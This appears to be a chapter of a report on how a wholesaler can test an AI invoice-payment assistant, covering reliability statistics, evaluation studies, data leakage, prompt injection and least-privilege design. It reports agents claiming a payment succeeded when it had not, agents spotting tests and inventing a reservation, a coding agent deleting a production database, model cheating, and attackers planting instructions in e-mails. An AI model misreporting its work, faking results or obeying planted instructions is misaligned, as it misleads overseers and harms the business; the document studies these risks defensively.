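The software firm might reach 300 tests by running 30 invoices ten times each. The repeats show whether the assistant is consistent, but they provide much less information about its accuracy on other invoices than new invoices would, because an assistant that reads a document correctly once will probably do so again.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. It uses the correlation ρ, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between documents. With *m* runs of each document, *n* results carry as much information as

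*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the firm's 300 results are worth 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. Putting 55 into the bound gives a rough upper limit of 5.3 per cent, or more than 500 wrong drafts a day instead of 99.

A correlation of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times and measured correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If the correlation is ρ, repeating an item can never give more information than 1/ρ independent results. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.258, but its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts still gave only as much information as about 407 independent answers.

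Nobody has measured the correlation for this assistant's invoices, and a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it, because identical results have no variation to analyse. Unless earlier tests provide an estimate, the cautious choice is to count each document once, which gives the firm 30 tests and a limit of 9.5 per cent.

Different documents can also provide overlapping evidence. Twenty invoices from one supplier share a layout, so the assistant may get them all right or all wrong. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this effect on a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem. The ordinary 95 per cent interval contained the true score 99 per cent of the time when the test questions came from many sources, but only 54 per cent of the time when they came from a few. The interval was about as wide in both cases, so a reader could not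 have seen the problem from the results. The wholesaler should ask how many suppliers, as well as how many invoices, the test included.

Whether repeats are useful depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished between "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the test) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Ten runs of 30 invoices give a good estimate of benchmark accuracy on those 30 invoices, but the wholesaler wants to know generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

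NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models it tested averaged about 83 per cent on both word problems about simple tables and exercises in formal logic, but they answered each table question more consistently. If the wholesaler's assistant always fails on the same invoices, staff can learn to recognise them and process them by hand. If it can occasionally fail on any invoice, running it twice and comparing the drafts would catch some of the errors.

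### Jobs with many steps

Preparing a payment can take many steps, from opening the e-mail to writing the draft. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent. A test report that gave only the success rate for each step would show 99 per cent throughout, even though nearly one payment in five would fail.

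In practice the steps are rarely independent. A smudged invoice may cause failures at several steps, which concentrates the failures in fewer jobs. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the share of jobs with no failed step can range from 80 per cent, if no two failures occur in the same job, to 99 per cent, if failures always occur together. A later step may also correct an earlier mistake.

It is therefore better to test the complete job than to test each step separately. If testers set a failure limit for each of the 20 steps, strict enough that 999 jobs in 1,000 would succeed, they would need about 60,000 trials of every step without a failure. Completing the whole job 2,995 times without a failure supports the same claim, and it also covers mistakes in passing results from one step to the next.

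Independence matters just as much when a second model checks the first. If each independently misreads one invoice in 100, both misread the same invoice only once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for aircraft software, where engineers had hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

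*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail together even if the teams never speak. Two models that read invoices, for example, may both struggle with a crossed-out total. The pair could then fail on up to one invoice in 100, and only testing them together would reveal the actual rate.

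### What the calculation assumes

The bound is valid only if the test invoices are a random sample of those the assistant will receive, the results are independent, nobody changes the assistant, and nobody tries to make it fail. Testers must also notice every wrong draft. If they miss half, a reported limit of 1 per cent is really 2 per cent.

*Representative inputs.* If the assistant never misreads typed invoices but misreads 5 per cent of handwritten ones, its failure rate depends on how many invoices are handwritten. In a test where 2 per cent are handwritten, it fails on one invoice in 1,000. At a wholesaler that buys from small farms, where 20 per cent are handwritten, it fails on one in 100. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another, so a result from another business that uses the assistant is a weak substitute for a test on the wholesaler's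 own invoices.

Failures with a common cause are not independent, and they arrive in bursts. For example, if a supplier changes its invoice template, the assistant could get the next 200 invoices wrong. The average error rate over a year might still be low, but a test in a quiet week would show no errors, and the wholesaler would learn almost nothing from it about the burst.

Test results can be added together only if they come from the same version of the system. If the assistant fails on the 250th invoice and an engineer fixes it, the 249 clean results belong to the old version, so 51 more clean results would not bring the new version's total to 300. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure caused by that fix.

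Fixing faults becomes less productive over time, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent ones early. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 time units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 after 74,364, so nearly 12 times as much testing had increased it less than fourfold.

An average failure rate doesn't limit the harm an attacker can do, because attackers don't pick e-mails at random. If each new wording of a forged e-mail has a one in 200 chance of fooling the assistant, a fraudster who tries 500 wordings has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. He can then send that wording to all 20 customers, and his success rate will be far above one in 200.

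Tests with attackers can still provide evidence, but counting the attempts is not enough. Kaur shows that the red team's method must also separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If a team breaks nine in ten unsafe systems but only one in ten safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to prompts from a fixed list that draws harm from unsafe systems once in 1,000 tries. A failed campaign by a team that breaks nine in ten of both kinds provides no evidence. These rates are illustrations, and a buyer will seldom know the real ones for the testers it hires.

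### Failures that nobody has seen yet

The finance director may worry more about failures missing from the software firm's list than about those on it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when testers have looked long enough for new kinds of failure.

Biologists can estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. The same method can be applied to kinds of failure. If 1,000 invoices produced eight failures with credit notes and four other kinds of failure that each happened once, the chance that the next invoice would reveal a new kind is about 4 in 1,000.

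The usual way of calculating this estimate's margin of error assumes that testers fixed the number of tests beforehand. In practice, they check the results every day and stop when they are satisfied. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit after every test, so that all the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Testers can then stop as soon as the limit falls below their threshold. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than the older estimate, even when the older estimate made no allowance for repeated checking.

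The method still requires inputs from real use, though an extension handles a known difference between test and use. Testers must also decide whether two failures are of the same kind. A team that files every wrong amount under "misread figure" will soon stop finding new kinds and end testing too early. The limit covers only new kinds of failure, so the firm has to deal separately with those it has already found.

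### Guidance on reporting uncertainty

Official guidance has begun to cover these statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including those that deploy them, with a section on analysing and reporting results. In August, NIST (2026) announced NAAIMES, a framework that organisations can adapt to many kinds of AI system. It recommends checking whether a test has enough items to detect the differences that matter, and comparing automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. But it leaves out the interpretation of results, so it does not cover whether 300 clean tests are enough.

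### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

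Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure, after a clean period *t*<sub>0</sub>, is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After a clean pilot of 30 days, the chance of another 30 clean days is one half, and the chance of a clean year is about 8 per cent. A short pilot is therefore little reason to expect a long clean run, though these odds don't mean that the assistant is bad.

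The wholesaler needs less reliability than an aircraft does, and its work is easier to test. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If the assistant takes 30 seconds per invoice, 2,995 tests take about 25 hours. A clerk who spends two minutes checking each answer would need about 100 hours, which is reasonable for a system that will handle thousands of payments a month.

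The same approach fails for rare disasters. To show that the assistant drafts a ruinous payment less than once in a million invoices, the wholesaler would need about three million test results without one, or 25 years' worth of its invoices.

### Evidence from outside the test

Combining a software firm's good record with a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to be modest. They calculated that if a firm's method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the new project fails. This figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

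Another reply is to improve a trusted product in small steps and use each version long enough to build up a record. This works only if each change is an improvement, and Littlewood and Strigini report that for some large systems, further fixes eventually became as likely to do harm as good. Releasing the assistant in stages also lets the wholesaler collect results on real invoices while a clerk checks each draft, but establishing an error limit ten times lower still takes ten times as many clean drafts.

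The committee that wrote the standard for aircraft software decided that available methods could not estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement and asked for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such evidence falls far short of the assurance needed. Security standards for AI that require testing but set no pass mark are open to the same objection, and they have less reason to omit one because tests can establish an error rate of one in 1,000.

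Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British guidance for nuclear plants that never let engineers assume safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and required separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. For the wholesaler, such a mechanism could be a cap on payments, enforced by ordinary code. The tests would then have to show that errors are rare enough for the clerks to handle, but would no longer have to rule out a single draft that could bankrupt the company.

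## Experiments that measured candidate properties

A cap on payments can stop a draft that would bankrupt the company, but the clerks still have to find the ordinary errors. These errors are easier to find if the assistant gives the same answer every time, cites passages that exist, and states less confidence when it is wrong. *The Checking Problem* measured these three properties, along with accuracy, on paperwork similar to the wholesaler's.

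### Six document tasks and two pass marks

Prerit Ahuja, an independent researcher, published the paper in July 2026. The experiment used six tasks from financial services: extracting 12 fields from a fund document, screening names against a list of 36 entries, checking whether a closing balance agrees with a log of transactions, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising a long filing, and comparing terms across four filings. Four models did every task in three configurations. In the plain configuration, the model only did the task. In the governed configuration, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each answer, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The verified configuration added a second pass, in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it.

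This makes 72 combinations of task, model and configuration. Ahuja ran each three times and scored 5,093 separate answers, such as a fund's management fee. A combination passed the demonstration bar if it got everything right in one run on one case. To pass the production bar, it had to meet four criteria. The last two columns of the table cover the combinations that passed the demonstration bar but failed the production bar.

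| Criterion | Requirement | Failed it | Failed only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99 per cent of answers are correct, over all cases and repeats | 22 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | Identical input gives identical output | 8 | 3 |
| Groundedness | At least 95 per cent of cited passages occur in the source | 6 | 0 |
| Detectability | Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 | 15 | 0 |

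The detectability score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar, and 32 of those also passed the production bar. Low accuracy was the main obstacle, contributing to 22 of the 25 failures. The other three failed only because their repeated runs disagreed, which nobody could have noticed in a single demonstration.

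Every model extracted all the fields correctly in every configuration, but only 80 per cent of the answers about balances were right. One open-weight model scored 93 per cent over all tasks and 32 per cent on balances. It did about as well as chance at saying whether a balance agreed with the log, and it gave the correct difference far less often. A demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question could have made it look competent. The wholesaler's assistant has to both read invoices and match them with orders in the ledger, so each job needs its own criterion.

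These results are a first measurement, and one person designed the experiment. The thresholds are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and Ahuja does not present them as a standard. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. On the two tasks with real filings, no combination met all the criteria that applied to it.

The samples are also small. Each combination was scored on about 71 answers, so a single mistake meant failing the accuracy criterion. By the bound for failure-free tests, even a perfect score on 71 answers rules out only error rates above about 4 per cent. Those answers covered only about 24 different questions, each asked three times. If the repeats add little information, a perfect score rules out less, because 24 correct answers are consistent with an error rate of 12 per cent. Some of the 32 combinations that passed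 may therefore be much less accurate than the criterion requires.

### How much a person still has to check

Ahuja also estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to leave errors in at most 1 per cent of the answers. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest stated confidence and stops at a set confidence level. Ahuja chose that level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a company would choose it in a pilot and then apply it to new work.

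| Configuration | Correct answers | Share to review | Stayed within the 1 per cent limit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 combinations | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Verified | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

A plain tool gives no confidence level, so the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the checking. If a clerk needs two minutes per invoice, checking all 10,000 invoices a month takes 333 hours, and checking 49 per cent of them takes 163. But in three of the 20 governed combinations, the clerk would have stopped checking too early and left too many errors.

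The second pass took 2.3 times as long as the plain configuration and did not improve accuracy. In the 15 comparisons where the two differed, the self-checked version was better four times and worse 11 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that self-checking reduces accuracy. Self-checking did raise the share of citations that occur in the source from 93.3 to 95.2 per cent.

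By the paper's own counts, the governed configuration broke the error limit in three combinations and the verified one in four, yet the paper says that only the verified one broke it. The 44 per cent is lower than the 47 per cent that Ahuja calculated as the minimum for someone who already knew where the errors were, so part of the apparent saving probably came from checking too little.

The saving also depends on two assumptions that the wholesaler can't take for granted. The first is that the stated confidence is informative, but it was a weak guide here. The average detectability score was 0.63 for governed tools and 0.65 for verified ones, both below the paper's threshold, and only 0.52 for summaries. The second is that the clerk corrects every error in the drafts she checks, since the calculation counts full review as leaving no errors.

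### The same task ten times

The wholesaler could also look for errors by running the assistant several times and comparing the results. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining several facts. Across ten identical runs, the agents took an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. On questions where they took at most two, 82 to 87 per cent of the answers were right, compared with 41 to 65 per cent where they took four or more. Question difficulty did not fully explain the difference.

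Mehta then let the agents answer only when three runs agreed. They answered 54 to 62 per cent of the questions and got 87 to 88 per cent of those right, 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run. For the accounts assistant, producing three drafts per invoice would triple the cost of running the model and still not catch errors where the model misreads an invoice the same way each time.

Repeating tests also matters when choosing between products. Mehta estimates that tests that run each task once rank models in the wrong order 29.3 per cent of the time. If two software firms each ran their test once, a small difference in their scores would give the wholesaler little evidence about which product is better.

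A fair repeat test needs an environment that stays the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 19 tasks and ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request, so any variation must come from the model. The wholesaler can do something similar by restoring the same copy of the ledger before every run. Otherwise, on the second run, the agent may find the draft left from the first and correctly decline to prepare another.

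Agents can be inconsistent in whether they succeed, too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two agents each attempted 79 computer-security puzzles ten times. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so on 39. A salesperson allowed several tries could present any of these as a success. Most of the gain in certainty came from the first five attempts, which suggests that a buyer with a fixed budget should run each case about five times and spend the rest of the budget on new cases.

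### Whether reliability has risen with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

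They measured the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It falls to 0.36 if four succeed and to 0.04 if three do. It therefore drops steeply as soon as the user can't be sure what will happen.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but an overall reliability score, which combined consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service benchmark and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark, and 62.8 per cent and 0.61 on the other. Consistency here also includes how similar the agent's steps and costs were from run to run.

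The way Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability may explain part of the slow rise. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a model that goes from solving none of its tasks to solving half of them can become less consistent while becoming far more useful. Most models also handled tool failures and format changes so well that their scores had little room to improve. The study used two benchmarks and tested one way of connecting the model to its tools on each, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have chosen other metrics. The results show that a buyer can't infer reliability from accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving.

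Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than broken tools did. Some models did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search. When *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varied tasks and judged an agent by whether it reached the right end state, success fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent, so the failure rate almost quadrupled. If the clerks write their own requests to the accounts assistant, testing it with one standard wording will probably overstate how well it does.

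Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their accuracy on average. Good calibration doesn't necessarily help a clerk choose which drafts to check. An assistant that reports 95 per cent confidence for every draft is well calibrated if 95 per cent of its drafts are correct, but it gives the wrong drafts the same confidence as the rest. The models' ability to pick out their own failures had not improved noticeably on GAIA, and on the customer-service tasks, ranking answers by confidence was no better than chance for most models. These results fit Ahuja's low detectability scores, so a supplier's claim that its assistant "knows when it is unsure" is worth testing separately.

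Rabanser and colleagues kept violations of safety rules out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Hsu and colleagues use floors for the same reason. The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

In an appendix, the researchers argue that such measurements could have given warning of three well-known failures, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database. They matched their metrics to these cases after the failures had happened, so the argument does not show that the scores predict failures.

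### Correct work that leaks data

An assistant can prepare every payment correctly and still reveal information to people who should not see it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, on behalf of the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They gave three agents 12 tasks, ten times each, with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who had attended, but share a note about possibly suing the other company only within its own company. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correct work and safe data handling, and a language model checked the record of each run against them.

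The agents met 74 to 94 per cent of the criteria for correct work and 80 to 100 per cent of those for safe handling, but only 15 to 58 per cent of runs met all the criteria.

One task resembles the wholesaler's business. A pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands to know who the supplier is and what it charges, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's tests, two agents handled the order correctly in every run but also broke at least one data-handling rule each time. The third agent broke none of these rules but made a few mistakes with the order. A test that measured only correct work would have ranked the third agent last.

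An agent can also look safe because it fails early. If it never sends an e-mail, it can't reveal anything confidential in one. Baek and colleagues marked criteria as not applicable in such cases and reported how often this happened, which was up to 19 per cent of the time. A buyer should ask for that number, because otherwise an agent that can't use the mailbox at all might get a perfect score for confidentiality.

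Some agents reported work they had not done. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and said the payment had gone through, although the browser still showed the payment page. It then said the booking was confirmed and added the flights to the calendar. Testers who read only the final message would have counted this as a success.

The two institutes agreed on the tasks and criteria but built their test environments separately, and their results differed. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent met all the criteria in 58 per cent of runs in Singapore's environment and 35 per cent in Korea's. On Korea's tasks, a different agent was the most accurate in each environment.

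### What the joint exercise found about the tests

The Singaporean and Korean study followed a larger exercise by an international network of government institutes. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods, not to rank models. One part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent handled 46 per cent of them safely and the other 23 per cent. Those rates are of little use to a buyer now, since the exercise dates from 2025, ran each task once and included many requests to do something harmful. Its findings about the tests are more useful.

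Seah and colleagues compared human annotators' verdicts with those of two language models acting as judges. One model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient. In one case, a model's output stated that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. If the software firm uses a model to grade its assistant, the error in the pass rate could be larger than the difference between a good product and a bad one.

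It helps to ask the judge narrower questions. Baek and colleagues asked theirs whether any e-mail contained an API key (a kind of password for programs), rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". People then reviewed a tenth of the records. The wholesaler often doesn't need a judge, because an ordinary program can compare the amount in a draft with the correct one.

Some tasks in the exercise were faulty. A simulated search tool rejected the commands that the real one accepts, so agents that used it correctly failed. In the computer-security part, a keyword search found signs of a broken environment in 40 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but their scores were probably too low. One set of instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

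The exercise's report also needs careful reading, because its analysis and its list of lessons differ on which agent did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output.

A few agents noticed they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for a social-security application and described the work as an exercise. In the later study by Baek and colleagues, an agent that couldn't open a booking site decided it was in a test environment, invented a reservation and went on to use the calendar. Such cases were rare, but they make both good and bad results harder to interpret. A dummy bank called "Test Bank" with account number 12345 would be a poor choice for the wholesaler's trial because it could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

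### Resistance to prompt injection

The joint exercise also tested prompt injection, using some tasks from the public benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. An agent received a harmless job, such as reading a file, and came across a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. It failed if it carried out any part of the harmful instruction or refused the harmless job. Without the second rule, an agent could pass by refusing every job.

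Some agents passed without resisting the attack. They copied the hidden instruction as if it were ordinary text, and Seah and colleagues concluded that the exercise needed more realistic injections.

Both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was harmless, including when someone had planted an instruction. The Canadian institute that studied these results suspects that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, rather than more cautious, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. By the same reasoning, replacing the accounts assistant's model with a more capable one could make it easier to deceive, even if it reads invoices better.

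Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. The share of planted instructions that an assistant ignores in a fixed test is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of how many it would ignore from a determined fraudster. This also applies to fixed tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. General reliability scores do not provide an estimate of resistance to attack either, since Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study.

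### When the test is wrong

A product's benchmark score may partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose considerably. The agents' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, because a confident, correct agent appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

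Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a similar correction. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific results, after the Princeton team changed the software that connects the model to its tools and fixed some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. The earlier score had understated what the model could do with different software.

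An error in the answer key can also inflate a model's score. In Ahuja's experiment, one answer key misclassified a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third seemed perfect because it had misclassified the client in the same way. The automatic checks on the paper's numbers all passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that seemed implausible.

Even with a correct answer key, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could misjudge the model's limit by a factor of more than 20.

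The wholesaler's own test can have the same faults. Its answer key is the set of payments clerks made last year, and some of those were mistakes. If the assistant disagrees with the key on 12 invoices, somebody should check the original documents before counting 12 errors. Somebody should also check a sample of the invoices where the two agree, since the assistant and the clerk may have overlooked the same credit note. The criteria must also define cheating. For instance, an assistant that finds last year's payment in the copied ledger and repeats it has not shown that it can read the invoice.

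### What the wholesaler can measure, and at what cost

| Property | How to measure it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts have the right amount and payee | Compare them with the correct payments for past invoices | Low, once somebody has checked the answer key |
| The same invoice gives the same draft | Run the test invoices several times on an unchanged copy of the ledger | Low |
| Cited passages exist | Search the source document for each one | Low |
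| The assistant copes with reworded requests and failed connections | Write variants of real requests, and interrupt a copy of the payment service | Moderate |
| It shows data only to the right people | Write rules for each task, fill a realistic mailbox, and have people review some of the verdicts | High |
| Its confidence is lower when it is wrong | Collect enough errors to compare with the correct answers | High if errors are rare |
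| It resists an attacker who adapts | Hire testers who keep changing their methods | High, and a pass proves little |
| It behaves the same outside a test | Make the test realistic, and look for signs that the agent noticed it | High, and a pass proves little |

The inexpensive tests need mostly machine time, so a supplier that has not done them has no good excuse.

The better the assistant is, the harder it is to measure detectability. If it makes four errors in 2,000 drafts, the wholesaler has only four wrong answers whose confidence it can compare with that of the correct ones. The wholesaler could add difficult invoices to the test to produce more errors, but the assistant's confidence on those may not reflect its confidence on ordinary ones. The clerk should keep checking every draft until enough errors on ordinary invoices have accumulated.

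Spending more on testing does not solve the problem with attackers or with agents that recognise a test. If testers make the mailbox more convincing, attack the assistant for another month and still find nothing, the finance director has a reason to start a small pilot, but not to let the assistant edit the list of approved accounts.

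## Limits on data and permissions as evidence from design

The wholesaler can protect its list of approved accounts without knowing how the assistant would behave under attack. It can give the assistant a login with read-only access to the list, so the database rejects any change the assistant attempts, whatever text prompted the attempt.

An engineer can show that the assistant is unable to edit the list by looking up its login's permissions, attempting an edit and confirming that the database rejects it. This result still holds if the software firm changes the model. Showing that the assistant will never try to edit the list is harder, because testers would have to predict its response to every possible e-mail. Where tests can't show that a system behaves reliably, as with determined fraudsters or one-in-a-million mistakes, an organisation can instead show that the system lacks the access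 to do serious harm.

The underlying principle, least privilege, is much older than language models. It means giving a system only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

### What the official texts say about access

Of the mandatory provisions on access in ETSI's standard EN 304 223, the most useful here is 5.1.2-6. It requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor can check this by comparing the permissions with the system's tasks. The accounts assistant, for example, needs to read orders but not the payroll records in the same database. However, a developer can justify more permissions by adding a function. If the software firm lets staff ask the assistant about their salaries, the assistant will need the payroll records too, so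 the wholesaler should settle the list of tasks first.

Provision 5.1.2-5 requires "data custodians", who control the permissions and integrity of data, to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. If the software firm adapted the model using the wholesaler's purchase contracts, the model might repeat prices from them, so the wholesaler shouldn't let suppliers chat with it. The provision doesn't mention data that the system reads in use, such as the prices in the ledger. These may be just as confidential, but the wholesaler has to rely on 5.1.2-6 for them.

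Under 5.2.2-3, developers must keep training data in separate training and development environments unless it is based on public data, so the software firm can't leave the wholesaler's old invoices on the server that runs the finished assistant. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite such controls (5.1.3-4).

In their more concrete guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should limit each permission to particular resources, operations and times, and use credentials that expire when the job is complete. They should also check permissions at every request instead of once at start-up, and prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs. The system's designers or operators,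 not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies refer readers to *AI Data Security*, guidance from May 2025, for protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. The wholesaler's records should therefore state that the assistant may log in to the ledger and which actions it may take.

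### Combinations of access

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker hides an instruction in the content that tells the model to collect the data and send it out, and the model follows it. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He also points out that data can leave through channels that don't look like communication, such as loading an image from a web address.

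Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate without human approval or another reliable check. Because Meta's rule includes changes of state, it covers fraudulent payments as well as stolen data. An assistant that reads invoices and sends payments without seeing anything confidential would avoid Willison's combination but could still pay a fraudster.

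The accounts assistant has all three properties. It reads outsiders' e-mails, searches the ledger and prepares payments. The wholesaler could remove any one of them, but the assistant would then be less useful.

| What the wholesaler restricts | How | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only invoices from long-standing suppliers | Clerks handle all other invoices | A fraudster takes over a long-standing supplier's mailbox |
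| Private data and sensitive systems | The assistant extracts figures but can't reach the ledger or payment service | Clerks match invoices with orders | It extracts a wrong figure |
| Changes and outside communication | The assistant sends no e-mails, and its drafts take effect only when a clerk releases them | Clerks spend time on every draft | A clerk releases a draft without reading it |

Meta lets an agent switch between permitted combinations during a session if the switch breaks the chain of attack. For example, an agent could search the internet first and lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hidden instruction from the internet could still distort the agent's answer, but it could not make the agent send internal data out.

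OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts outside communication. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomes it because it limits outgoing requests by fixed rules instead of relying on another model to detect attacks. OpenAI says hidden instructions can still affect the accuracy of a response. For the wholesaler, such a mode would help protect the price list but would not stop a wrong payment made through an approved channel.

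### Keeping outside text away from the decisions

For jobs that need all three properties, designers can separate the part of the system that reads outside text from the part that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

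| Pattern | How it works | What text hidden in an invoice can still do |
|---|---|---|
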